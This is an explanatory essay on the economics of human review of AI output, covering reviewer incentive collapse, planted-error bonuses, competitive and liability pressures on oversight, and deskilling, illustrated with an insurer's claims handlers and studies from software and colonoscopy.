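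However, this bonus would be hard to use, because the insurer would have to establish the right answer to all 1,000 claims, which is the work it hired the handler to do. It would also have to know the error rate in advance. And 39% of the handlers who did what the insurer wanted would lose about €13,000 through bad luck.

Fines would also avoid the collapse. A fine of F for each missed error produces the effort e = F·p. The employer collects it only when an error gets through, so the expected fine at a 50% catch rate is 0.25 units, whatever the AI system's error rate. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the fine needed for that catch rate would be €8,000 per missed error, and few claims handlers would sign such a contract. The threat of dismissal works somewhat like a fine, but it motivates reviewers only if the job is better than their alternatives, so an employer who relies on it will probably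 have to pay higher wages.

### Why checking can stop suddenly

In the example above, effort declines smoothly as p falls, but in the model of Huang and colleagues it can stop all at once. A worker in their model can do a task alone, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over without checking. If a check finds an error, the worker redoes the task. The worker and the institution both want the task to succeed, but the institution has more at stake and bears only part of the cost of the worker's effort.

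With the paper's default values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI system 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, while failure costs them 6 and 12. The institution counts 30% of the worker's effort as a cost to itself. If doing the task alone costs the worker 2.5, the outcomes are:

| What the worker does | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
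|---|---|---|
| Does the task alone | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Uses the AI's output unchecked | 3.1 | 4.9 |

A worker who is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI system gains 1.1 by delegating without checking the work, while the institution loses 1.85. The worker saves 2.5 in effort but loses 1.4 because the task succeeds less often.

The jump occurs because both the loss of 1.4 and the saving are proportional to the share of tasks the worker hands over, so if one task is worth handing over, all of them are. Someone who is poor at checking switches when the cost of doing a task alone passes 1.4. At 1.39 they delegate nothing, and at 1.41 they delegate everything without checking. The worker barely gains from the change, but the institution loses about 2.2 per task. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) also finds a threshold at which effort drops straight to zero, in a model where the AI system's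 reliability determines whether people trust it.

The jump is less abrupt if delegating becomes more awkward the more a worker does it. When Huang and colleagues add a little of this awkwardness, the share of unchecked tasks rises from none to all as the cost of working alone goes from 1.4 to 1.6. Workers also differ, so a department's average rate of checking might decline gradually while individuals change abruptly. A manager who watches only the average could miss that some handlers have stopped checking altogether.

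Skill at checking matters more than speed at the original task. When doing the task alone costs 2.5, a worker who would find less than about 26% of the AI system's errors, even with their most thorough check, does not check at all. A slightly more skilled worker does check, but less than the institution would want. The institution gains from giving a worker the AI system only if that worker's most thorough check would find more than about 43% of its errors.

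A better AI system can leave the institution worse off here too. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, still below the worker's 75%. A worker who is bad at checking and for whom the task costs 1.0 stops doing the task and delegates all of it to the AI without checking the output. The value to the institution falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on a clinician who diagnosed 38 patients from chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 cases entirely right alone and 15 with the AI system's help, which took about a third less time. The system alone got 14. This looks like the pattern in the model, in which the worker saves effort and the employer gets worse results, but a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance. The model also predicts that this clinician would have preferred to work without AI.

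### Planted errors

The reviewer's incentive to check disappears as the AI system's errors do, so Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant wrong outputs in a share ρ of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus b for each one corrected. In the simple version of the model, the reviewer then chooses e = ρ·b, which does not depend on the AI system's error rate. With errors planted in 5% of cases and a bonus of 10 units, the reviewer catches half of all errors, planted or genuine. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 units per case, or €4 for the insurer.

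Companies that pay people to label data already insert "gold" questions, to which the companies know the answers. When labellers are shown an AI system's suggested answer, a gold question can reveal careless review only if the suggestion is wrong, because a labeller can pass by accepting a correct one.

Airport security shows that planting errors is practical in routine work. Software called threat image projection adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the weapon was not there. Airports use it mainly to train and monitor screeners, who do not earn a bonus for each weapon they spot, so it is weaker evidence of how people respond to the payments in the model.

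The evidence for the payments comes entirely from simulated labellers, who responded to incentives because the researchers had programmed them to. Yin and colleagues combined planted errors with a better way of choosing which cases people should label, and tested this on survey data and protein data. It reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for about 70% to 80% less money. It still did better when the labellers responded to bonuses only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the employer expected.

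Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. A handler's effort depends on how likely they think it is that the draft on the screen is a test. If clues reduce that belief from 5% to 4% for ordinary drafts, the catch rate on genuine errors falls from 50% to 40%. A handler who can always tell the difference will approve real claims unread and still collect every bonus, while the insurer records an excellent catch rate.

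The most convincing planted error is a real mistake that the AI system made in the past and a person corrected. Such mistakes may be scarce, and may look dated after the supplier updates the system. An employer can also alter correct outputs, but the size of the change matters. If the insurer changes a €1,000 payment to €1,010, a careful handler may reasonably let it pass, while €10,000 would be obvious at a glance. A planted error can be easy to correct, as long as finding it takes the same careful reading as finding a real one.

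The insurer must also stop planted errors from taking effect. If it plants errors in 5,000 of 100,000 drafts and handlers miss half, its software must intercept 2,500 wrong decisions after a person has approved them. If the software fails to intercept 1% of these, the insurer would make 25 wrong decisions that it had created itself. With an AI error rate of 0.1%, handlers would catch only about 50 genuine errors, so those 25 decisions would cancel half of the benefit of catching them. Interception is fairly easy when payments go out in a batch at a set time, and much harder when an AI agent acts within seconds of approval. Invented claims would be safer than altered drafts of real ones, but a handler could discover that a claim was invented by, for example, phoning the plumber named in it.

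Bonuses for finding errors may also encourage handlers to overturn correct drafts, an effect the model leaves out. A handler who knows that one draft in twenty contains a planted error has good reason to be suspicious of the other nineteen. The insurer would probably need to reduce the bonus for each correct draft a handler overturns, so it would also need to know the right answer to some ordinary claims.

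Even if planted errors work perfectly, they cannot make review worthwhile when the AI system is reliable enough to run without it. At €4 a claim, the scheme pays for itself only if the error rate is above 0.4%, before counting the cost of running it. At an error rate of 0.1%, handlers would see about fifty planted errors for every genuine one.

### Paying for the work instead of the result

An employer could reward workers directly for checking. When Huang and colleagues add a reward worth a fifth of the cost of checking, more workers check and the institution loses less from careless delegation. But the effect is modest. In the earlier example, a worker would check only if the most thorough check found at least 22% of errors, compared with 26% without the reward. The institution would also have to observe the checking to reward it, which is the original difficulty.

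In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested something similar on real people. They first show that accepting inferior AI advice can be rational. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working out the answer takes effort worth 1 penny. A person who cares only about money and effort will accept the AI's answer unless it is more than about 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. Training would not change this, because the person already knows the AI is worse.

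In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they could accept an AI system's label or choose their own. One group earned 6 pence per correct label. A second earned 3 pence per correct label, plus 3 more if they had chosen it themselves. A third earned 3 pence per correct label, plus 6 more if they had chosen it themselves and the AI system's confidence was low.

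| | No bonus | Bonus on every photo | Bonus on low-confidence photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct labels | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photos completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every photograph made people look far more independent but slightly less accurate. Many gamed it by opting to choose their own label and then entering the AI's. This happened 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. An insurer that paid handlers for "independent review" could expect the same, and its records would show many independent decisions even where handlers had copied the AI.

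The targeted bonus did better. On photographs that people usually judge better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. But participants found the task more mentally demanding and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 16.3 correct labels per person without a bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. An employer who needs accuracy may still find this trade-off worthwhile.

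The experiment does not settle whether bonuses can keep people alert to rare errors. Holstein and colleagues chose a third of the photographs because people beat the AI on them, so participants had frequent reasons to disagree with it. Five minutes is also too short for boredom to set in. A fairer test for the insurer would follow handlers for months while they reviewed drafts that were nearly always right.

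Paying for process probably works best when evidence of the process is hard to fake. A handler can leave a file open for six minutes while doing something else, but a note of what the plumber said on the phone is harder to invent, and a manager can verify it with one call.

### Changing the AI or the job

Selective review also makes attention cheaper to pay for if people can tell where the AI system is likely to fail. Suppose 1% of the insurer's drafts are wrong, but all the errors fall within an identifiable tenth of claims, where 10% are wrong. The insurer can leave the other claims unreviewed and pay 5 units for each correct draft in the risky tenth. This costs about €8 per claim, averaged over all claims, compared with about €800 when the errors could be anywhere. It prevents the same €10 of losses, so even simple accuracy pay is now worth its cost.

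This is why the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Qi and Wang cite a study by Guan and colleagues, which also finds that the machine that is most accurate alone may not give the best results once people respond to it. An insurer comparing two suppliers might therefore do better with the less accurate system if its mistakes were easier to find.

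Current systems may fail less predictably. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes generative AI that can be excellent on one request and confidently wrong on another that differs by a few words. Users need to know how reliable it is on their particular request, but they usually see only a general measure of quality. They may go by the system's confidence instead. Agarwal and colleagues found in their fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That saves time if the confidence is justified, but leaves confident errors almost unchecked.

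The Wharton summary also advises firms to redesign reviewers' jobs so that people decide when to trust the AI system instead of monitoring everything it does. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, give reasons to expect many firms to do the opposite. In their model, careful work always succeeds and minimal work succeeds with probability q. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the firm must pay at least the difference in effort cost between the two, divided by 1 − q. They assume that AI reduces the effort cost of minimal work more than that of careful work, so the difference grows and the required pay rises.

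Here is an example with invented numbers. Careful work costs an employee €10 of effort and produces a result worth €24, while minimal work costs €4 and succeeds half the time. The firm must pay €12 for a good result to make careful work as worthwhile to the employee as minimal work. This leaves the firm with €12 and the employee €2 better off. AI then reduces the cost of careful work to €9 and of minimal work to €1. The firm would now have to pay €16 to get careful work and would keep only €8, so it pays a flat €1 for minimal work instead and keeps €11 on average. The firm is €1 worse off than before AI and the employee €2 worse off, even though careful work with AI would have created the most value after subtracting the employee's effort.

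A firm in this position might want to ban AI, but employees can use a chatbot secretly. Fahn and colleagues call the careful, better-paid role a "good job" and the minimal one a "bad job". In a claims department, someone in a good job might investigate doubtful claims, while someone in a bad job would just click "approve".

The divisor 1 − q is the chance that careless work fails. If AI makes careless work succeed 99% of the time, the required pay is a hundred times the difference in effort, which is again incentive collapse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same effect in investment. Better AI raises the chance that a project succeeds even when the employee shirks, so employees can command more pay for not shirking.

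Like Yin and colleagues' result, Fahn and colleagues' conclusion depends on employers being unable to fine workers. It also applies mainly to workers whose other job options are poor. A firm that has to pay well to attract staff can often make that pay conditional on careful work at little extra cost. An insurer might therefore find it easier to sustain careful review with a few experienced adjusters than with a large team on low wages, although market pressure may push it towards the large team.

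### Professional pride and fear of blame

The reviewers in these models care only about money and effort. Real reviewers often take pride in their work, and many would read a file properly without extra pay. Knowledge at Wharton asserts that professional norms "alone are not enough" to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. These models can't establish this because they leave out norms, but they can help show which kinds of pride are likely to last.

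In the simple model, the satisfaction a handler gets from each error they catch works exactly like a bonus, so its effect on effort is proportional to p and fades as errors become rare. Someone who joined the department to catch fraudsters may lose interest after a month without finding one. Satisfaction from doing each check properly does not depend on finding anything, so it adds the same amount of effort at any error rate. Employers might encourage this second kind of satisfaction by discussing how handlers reached their decisions, including correct approvals, instead of celebrating only the big catches. Neither the simulations nor the photograph experiment tests whether it survives years of uneventful checking.

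Fear of blame motivates a reviewer in the same way as a fine. To keep catching 50% of errors when one draft in a thousand is wrong, a claims handler must dread each missed error as much as losing €8,000. A doctor who could miss a tumour may well feel that way, but a handler who could let through a wrong €2,000 payment is unlikely to. Incentive collapse is therefore probably a weaker argument in medicine than in routine claims.

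Staff are also blamed only for errors that someone discovers. A claims handler has more to fear from paying a fraudulent claim that an auditor may find than from refusing an honest customer who then drops the claim.

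## Why organisations buy less oversight than is worthwhile

An insurer, like its handlers, has less to fear from wrongly refusing a claim than from wrongly paying one. So even if careful review were easy to buy, the insurer might buy less of it than is worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted, not just its own.

### Harm that falls on other people

In the earlier example of 10,000 claims with a 2% error rate, the average review was worth €6.20 after costs, counting the full €2,000 loss from each uncaught error. If three-quarters of that loss falls on claimants, correcting errors saves the insurer an average of €6 per review instead of €24. False overrides and handlers' time still cost it €17.80, so it loses €11.80 per review. Its break-even error rate rises from 1.5% to 5.8%. Between those two rates, the insurer saves money by not checking, but the insurer and claimants combined lose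 money. At a 2% error rate, full review pays for itself only if the insurer bears at least about 74% of the loss.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy around this problem. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle many kinds of task with broad autonomy.) Each task in the model has two costs. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power, so it falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify is w × t / S, where w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time until the truth about the output is known, and S is the reviewer's experience. A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a person's wage. It checks the output when the check costs less than its verification budget, which is the most it will pay for safety.

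The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose AI is the cheaper option for 70 of 100 tasks in a claims department and people can afford to check 60, but only 40 tasks are in both groups. The gap is 10 tasks, yet the department will run 30 unchecked. Catalini and colleagues point out this difference and place the unchecked tasks in a "Runaway Risk Zone". If AI became cheaper than people at every task and people could still afford to check only 60, the zone would grow to 40.

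A firm in the model chooses the verification budget that minimises the cost of checking plus its own share of the harm from unchecked work. The budget rises with that share and with the number of AI agents the firm runs. If the firm pays for none of the harm, it loses money on any checks beyond the minimum, so unchecked deployment is "privately rational" however much damage it does to others.

Catalini and colleagues derive this conclusion from assumptions and do not measure the gap. They take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and they assume that people do fewer routine tasks as AI takes on more. They only sketch the argument that firms deploy too much AI, and leave the full mathematics to a later version. Their treatment of the cost to verify is also debatable. In the model, a check is expensive whenever the truth takes years to come out, because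 the reviewer remains responsible in the meantime. But a handler can compare a draft with the policy in six minutes, even if the customer might sue three years later. Some tasks also belong in the Runaway Risk Zone, because nobody should pay for a check that costs more than the total loss it would prevent for everyone affected.

One check can also help many firms, which gives each of them a reason to wait for another to pay. Suppose ten insurers use the same supplier's system, and a thorough test would cost €30,000 and save each of them €10,000. The test is worth €100,000 in total, but no insurer gains by paying for it alone. Catalini and colleagues also give this as a reason to expect too little checking. The insurers could avoid this by splitting the bill or asking the supplier to pay.

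### When a rival stops checking

Competition can lead even a firm that bears most of the harm to stop checking. Suppose two insurers each earn €10 million a year while both check their AI drafts. The checks cost each insurer €2 million and prevent €2.5 million of harm to the insurer and €1.5 million to its claimants. An insurer with no rival would keep checking, because stopping would save it €2 million but cost it €2.5 million. But an insurer that stops can settle claims faster. Suppose this wins it customers worth €1 million in profit from a rival that still checks. The table gives each insurer's profit in millions of euros, with the first insurer's profit first.

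| | Second insurer checks | Second insurer stops |
|---|---|---|
| First insurer checks | 10.0 and 10.0 | 9.0 and 10.5 |
| First insurer stops | 10.5 and 9.0 | 9.5 and 9.5 |

The first insurer earns €0.5 million more if it stops checking, whatever the second does. The second faces the same choice, so both stop, and each earns €9.5 million instead of €10 million. Their claimants lose another €3 million in total, which brings the combined loss to €4 million a year, leaving aside the value of faster payment. An insurer that went back to checking alone would lose a further €0.5 million.

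The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many customers switch insurers. If faster settlement won business worth less than €0.5 million, both insurers would keep checking. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that competitive pressure gives some companies a motive to deploy AI before people have fully checked it. The strength of that pressure relative to the cost of errors will vary a great deal between industries, and nobody seems to have measured it.

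### Output that outruns review

A firm can also cut oversight without deciding to, by raising output faster than it adds reviewers. Suppose a handler spends seven hours a day reviewing 70 drafts, or six minutes on each. If a manager raises the target to 140 drafts in the same hours, the handler has three minutes for each. Under Lijo's assumption that a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error, the catch rate falls from 70% to 45%. At a 2% error rate, the handler then misses about 31 errors in a 20-day month, up from about 8. The manager's target measures only output, so it doesn't reflect this increase.

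*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in merged "pull requests", which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026.

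The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Automated reviewers covered much of the difference.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed 68% of pull requests, but the total had grown so much that this was still about 2.4 times as many as before. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Much of the extra human review was also thin, since the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment.

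Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If human reviewers had been stopping many changes that would have immediately broken the product, and automated reviewers had missed them, reverts should have become more common. The lost human reviews may have been worth little, or the automated ones may have been an adequate substitute.

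Reverts are a narrow measure of quality. A change is reverted only if someone notices a fault and considers it bad enough to undo the whole change instead of patching it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also estimate that pull requests to fix bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and they cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Reverts per developer still rose 1.4-fold, because output grew while the share reverted stayed steady. Code review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and if that knowledge declined, the revert rate would not show it for a long time.

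The company may therefore have made a sensible trade or created problems for later. It could not tell which from its measure of success, because a merged pull request counted the same whether a colleague had studied it or just clicked "approve".

Review seems to be getting less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI throughout the period, but the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes made with AI. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. Part of this fall may be because changes have become longer, with more routine lines that need no comment.

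### Savings that show and losses that do not

If the insurer in the 10,000-claim example disbands its review team, it saves €80,000 a year in handlers' time, and the saving appears in the next quarter's accounts. It also loses the team's benefit, which before staff costs is €142,000 a year. This is the €240,000 of errors the handlers would have caught minus the €98,000 of false overrides they would have made. The accounts show neither amount, because both depend on what the team would have done.

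The extra losses are included in the total cost of claims, but they would be almost impossible to see there. If the standard deviation of a single claim is €4,000, the total for 10,000 claims varies by about €400,000 from year to year by chance alone. To show with ordinary statistical confidence that costs had risen by €142,000, the insurer would need more than 60 years of accounts from before the cut and as many from after it. This also assumes that the uncaught errors are overpayments. If they are wrongful refusals, the total cost of claims falls when handlers stop catching them, and the insurer appears to have saved on claims as well as on oversight.

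Savings also arrive sooner than losses. Suppose a manager saves €1 million a year by cutting reviewers, but creates a 15% chance each year of a €10 million loss. The expected loss is €1.5 million a year, so the cut is a mistake. But a manager who stays for three years has a 61% chance of leaving with €3 million in savings and no disaster. Catalini and colleagues describe such costs as "hidden debt" that comes due only when the truth about the output emerges. One of their examples is the US property company Zillow, whose house-buying business collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm had systematically overvalued homes. The case illustrates the delay, but does not show that more reviewers would have prevented the loss. Even after a failure, people may disagree about its cause, as Amazon and the *Financial Times* did over Amazon's outages.

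Useless checks can also survive because accounts don't record the losses that oversight prevents. A review team that catches almost nothing can claim to deter fraud or prevent disasters, and a cautious manager may not want to test the claim. Firms probably keep some useless reviews for this reason. But when managers are under pressure to cut costs, reviewers are hard to defend, because their salaries are known and the losses they prevent can only be estimated.

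### Skill that nobody pays to renew

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what Mitchell and colleagues summarise as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues think the same applies to people who oversee AI agents. Employers used to get the skill needed for oversight free, because staff developed it by doing the work. For example, an insurer whose handlers settled every claim themselves did not have to pay separately to keep them able to assess a burst pipe.

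The most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared unaided procedures at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced AI and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 1,443 unaided procedures by 19 experienced doctors, who found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The centres did not assign patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) adds that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall, and that the study now carries a correction.

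*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. However, given the margin of error, the rate for experienced doctors could have fallen to roughly 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

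Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were using AI on other patients at the time, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Even a temporary effect matters for oversight, because when an AI system fails without warning, the people who take over, like the Polish doctors, will have been using AI until very recently.

Research on pilots also links skill to recent practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. In other simulator tests, pilots who relied on automation kept their physical flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, and reviewing claims depends almost entirely on thinking skills.

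Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, derive how much practice would keep such skill constant in staff whom the AI system normally outperforms. The system fails in a share π of cases, and a person works on a share h of all cases. They learn from the failures among their own cases at rate φ, and lose skill at rate γ on the cases they leave to the system. Skill stays level when the two balance:

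φ·π·h = γ·(1 − h), which gives h = γ / (φ·π + γ)

With φ = 1 and γ = 0.05, the share of cases people must work on rises from a third when the system fails 10% of the time to five-sixths when it fails 1% of the time, because a more reliable system produces fewer failures to learn from. Bauer estimates that the share is 75% in software development and 92% in radiology, where AI fails less often, but the rates of learning and skill loss behind these estimates were not measured directly.

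The steep rise depends on assuming that people learn only when the AI system fails. A handler who works out a claim from scratch surely learns something even if the system would have been right. Bauer extends the formula to allow for this. The last column below uses that extension, assuming people learn a tenth as much from a case the system gets right as from a failure.

| AI failure rate | Share people must work, learning only from failures | Share if correct cases teach a tenth as much |
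|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 21% |
| 5% | 50% | 26% |
| 1% | 83% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 33% |

The share still rises as the system improves, but it levels off at about a third. The formula also applies to each worker, not to the whole department. An insurer with 20 handlers could keep three of them in practice by having those three work five-sixths of their cases by hand, or about an eighth of the department's claims. That is expensive, but much less so than it first appears from the formula.

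A firm that considers only its own fallback tends to do the opposite of what the formula requires. Singh and colleagues show that as the AI system becomes more reliable, the firm expects to need its staff's skill less often and gives them less practice. Gan and Gan reach a similar result for an automated checker that helps people find errors. In their numerical example, staff with the best checker find 99.3% of errors while it works, compared with 86.8% for staff with the weakest. But the organisation with the best checker stops routine practice, so when the checker first fails, its staff find only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff used to the weakest. The organisation starts rebuilding its skills at once, so the difference shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods.

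In this example, an organisation keeps no skill at all if it bears less than about 3% to 6% of the harm from errors, with the exact threshold depending on how long each failure lasts. Training takes time, so even managers who plan to retrain people when the need arises must keep some spare skill. If training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose 10% of their skill each period, the organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs. An insurer that would need ten capable handlers in an outage would therefore need to keep about fourteen.

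### Where the next reviewers come from

Most experienced reviewers started out doing routine work. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this route to experience the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simplest version of their model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work or simulated practice and decays at a constant rate, so its long-run level is proportional to that time. If AI takes over 60% of routine work and no simulated practice replaces it, experience eventually falls by 60%. The model makes the cost of verification inversely proportional to experience, so each check then costs two and a half times as much.

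The number of experienced reviewers would fall slowly. An insurer that has 40, loses 5% of them each year and trains no one would still have about 24 after ten years, but it would start saving the cost of training juniors in the first month.

Even an insurer that plans ahead may not train enough people, because trained staff can leave. Suppose training costs €30,000 and makes a junior worth €50,000 more to any insurer. If there is an even chance that a rival hires the junior before the insurer benefits, the insurer expects to get back only €25,000. The economist Gary Becker, whose 1962 analysis Singh and colleagues discuss, expected workers to pay for such training by accepting low wages while they learned. That arrangement worked when juniors did useful routine work, but if AI does that work for less, a junior has little to offer in exchange for training.

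Bauer cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and a fall of about 20% among young software developers. These figures measure employment rather than skill, and a resulting shortage of good reviewers would take years to appear. Those who are hired may also learn less. In an experiment cited by Singh and colleagues, programmers who used AI to learn a new code library gained little speed on average and became worse at reading and debugging code unaided.

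### What may correct the shortfall

Many cuts in oversight are efficient. At an error rate below 1.5%, full review of the insurer's claims loses money even counting every euro that claimants lose. Letting staff's skills lapse can also be efficient. In Gan and Gan's example, the organisation that does so bears the full harm of its errors and still has lower expected costs than it would with a weaker checker. Requiring it to keep enough skill to find half of all errors during a failure would raise its costs by about 15%. Staff could find about as many without extra practice if they were told to be more suspicious during an outage. Accepting false alarms on 20% of correct work instead of 5% would raise the share of errors they find from 21.5% to 50.6%.

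Repeated dealings can also remove the incentive to be the first to stop checking. Suppose the two insurers face the same choice every year, and each would respond to the other's stopping by stopping too. Stopping first then gains an insurer €0.5 million in the first year and costs it €0.5 million in every later year, so any insurer that plans more than a year or two ahead would keep checking. This works only if each can tell when the other has stopped, and from outside, a claim that a handler studied looks the same as one that nobody read.

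Customers face this difficulty too, and reputation protects some of them better than others. A company that insures 500 rented flats makes enough claims to notice a run of bad refusals, and can take a large contract elsewhere. A homeowner may claim once in ten years and never learn whether the decision was typical. Brokers and consumer groups can help by pooling many people's experience. Bauer finds that a public record of how providers deal with AI failures gives them a reason to keep their staff skilled, even when no contract rewards them for doing so. It is unclear how such a record would form or how much clients would rely on it.

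The labour market may push in the same direction. Singh and colleagues find that when workers care strongly about what a job will teach them, firms may compete for staff by offering more hands-on work, sometimes more than they would if their staff could not leave. But this mostly benefits the more skilled among the workers whom AI outperforms. The least skilled, who are cheapest to train to a useful standard, may get less practice than before.

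Simulated practice could make skill much cheaper to maintain. The law already requires nuclear operators and pilots to have a minimum amount of recent practice, and nuclear operators rehearse rare emergencies on simulators. An insurer could ask each handler to settle 20 old claims a month without AI and compare the answers with what investigators later established. At half an hour each, the claims would take about 6% of a handler's working time. Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice teaches specific skills better than traditional clinical training. It is less certain that simulation can replace the variety of real work, and Catalini and colleagues argue that it can train people only up to the limit of current knowledge. Old claims would not prepare a handler for a new kind of fraud or an unfamiliar policy, and the AI system may well fail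 on those too.

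## How liability, insurance and regulation change the calculation

In the example of 10,000 burst-pipe claims with a 2% error rate, review loses the insurer money because claimants bear three-quarters of the €2,000 loss from each uncaught error. Liability law can change this by making the insurer compensate them. If every wronged claimant recovered the full €1,500, the insurer's L (its loss from an uncaught error) would rise from €500 to €2,000, the same as society's. The insurer would then gain an average of €6.20 per review instead of losing €11.80.

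Under full liability, the insurer would bear everyone's losses from errors, so it would choose, without being told, to review claims only where that saves more than it costs. A regulator who wanted the same result would have to know the error rate, the share of errors that checks catch and the cost of a check.

### Why firms seldom face the full loss

Only claimants who notice the error, pursue it and win receive compensation, so a homeowner who never learns that the policy covered the pipe recovers nothing. At a 2% error rate, full review pays for itself only if about two-thirds of wronged claimants recover everything they lost.

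Others will find that a lawsuit isn't worth the cost. A claimant with an even chance of proving a €1,500 loss can expect to recover €750, which is less than the €1,000 in legal fees. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, points out that the rules on who pays legal costs therefore determine which claims reach court.

Larger damages could make up for the difficulty of proving fault. If claimants can prove fault half the time, doubling the damages would restore the firm's expected loss. Bauer applies this idea to contracts in which a professional firm promises a client a fixed sum if its work fails. Courts in common-law countries may strike down such a sum if it is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. In Bauer's calibration, damages could be high enough in only two of ten combinations of occupation and common-law setting: British software development and British auditing.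 These numbers are illustrative, but a firm that cannot promise larger damages can sensibly keep logs and audit trails that make its faults easier to prove.

A firm also cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a contractor settles claims for several insurers, and one draft in 100,000 contains an error that would cost €50 million. If reviewers catch 60% of such errors, a contractor able to pay the full €50 million would save an average of €300 per review. One with €1 million in assets would save only €6, less than the €8 cost of the handler's time. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) recounts Hay and Spier's 2005 suggestion that manufacturers might cover what users cannot pay.

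Firms can also pass the loss to someone else. An insurer might negotiate a contract that requires the supplier to reimburse it for damages, which gives the insurer less reason to check the system's output but gives the supplier a reason to improve the system. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright lawsuits over its AI software's output. The insurer might also blame an error on one handler and discipline them, which costs much less than giving every handler more time.

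### Should the user or the developer pay?

De Chiara and colleagues model what happens when the law makes either the operator or the developer of an AI system pay for harm to third parties. The operator chooses between a safe option and a risky one that pays more but may harm someone else. If the operator is an insurer, for example, paying a claim is the safe option and refusing it is the risky one. The AI system recommends one of the two. In some cases the system is "reliable" and its recommendation is right, and in the rest its recommendation is effectively random. The operator can pay for a check that sometimes reveals that the recommendation was random.

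This example applies the model's formulas to invented numbers. Refusing a claim saves the insurer €1,000, and without advice half of its refusals would be wrong. A wrong refusal costs the claimant €2,000 and the insurer €3,000 in lost reputation. A check costs €100 and exposes 60% of guesses. The table shows what the insurer does when the system recommends a refusal.

| Share of cases in which the AI is reliable | If the insurer is liable | If the developer is liable |
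|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Pays the claim | Pays the claim |
| 25% to 44% | Pays the claim | Checks, then refuses if it finds no fault |
| 44% to 67% | Checks, then refuses if it finds no fault | Checks, then refuses if it finds no fault |
| 67% to 89% | Checks, then refuses if it finds no fault | Refuses without checking |
| Above 89% | Refuses without checking | Refuses without checking |

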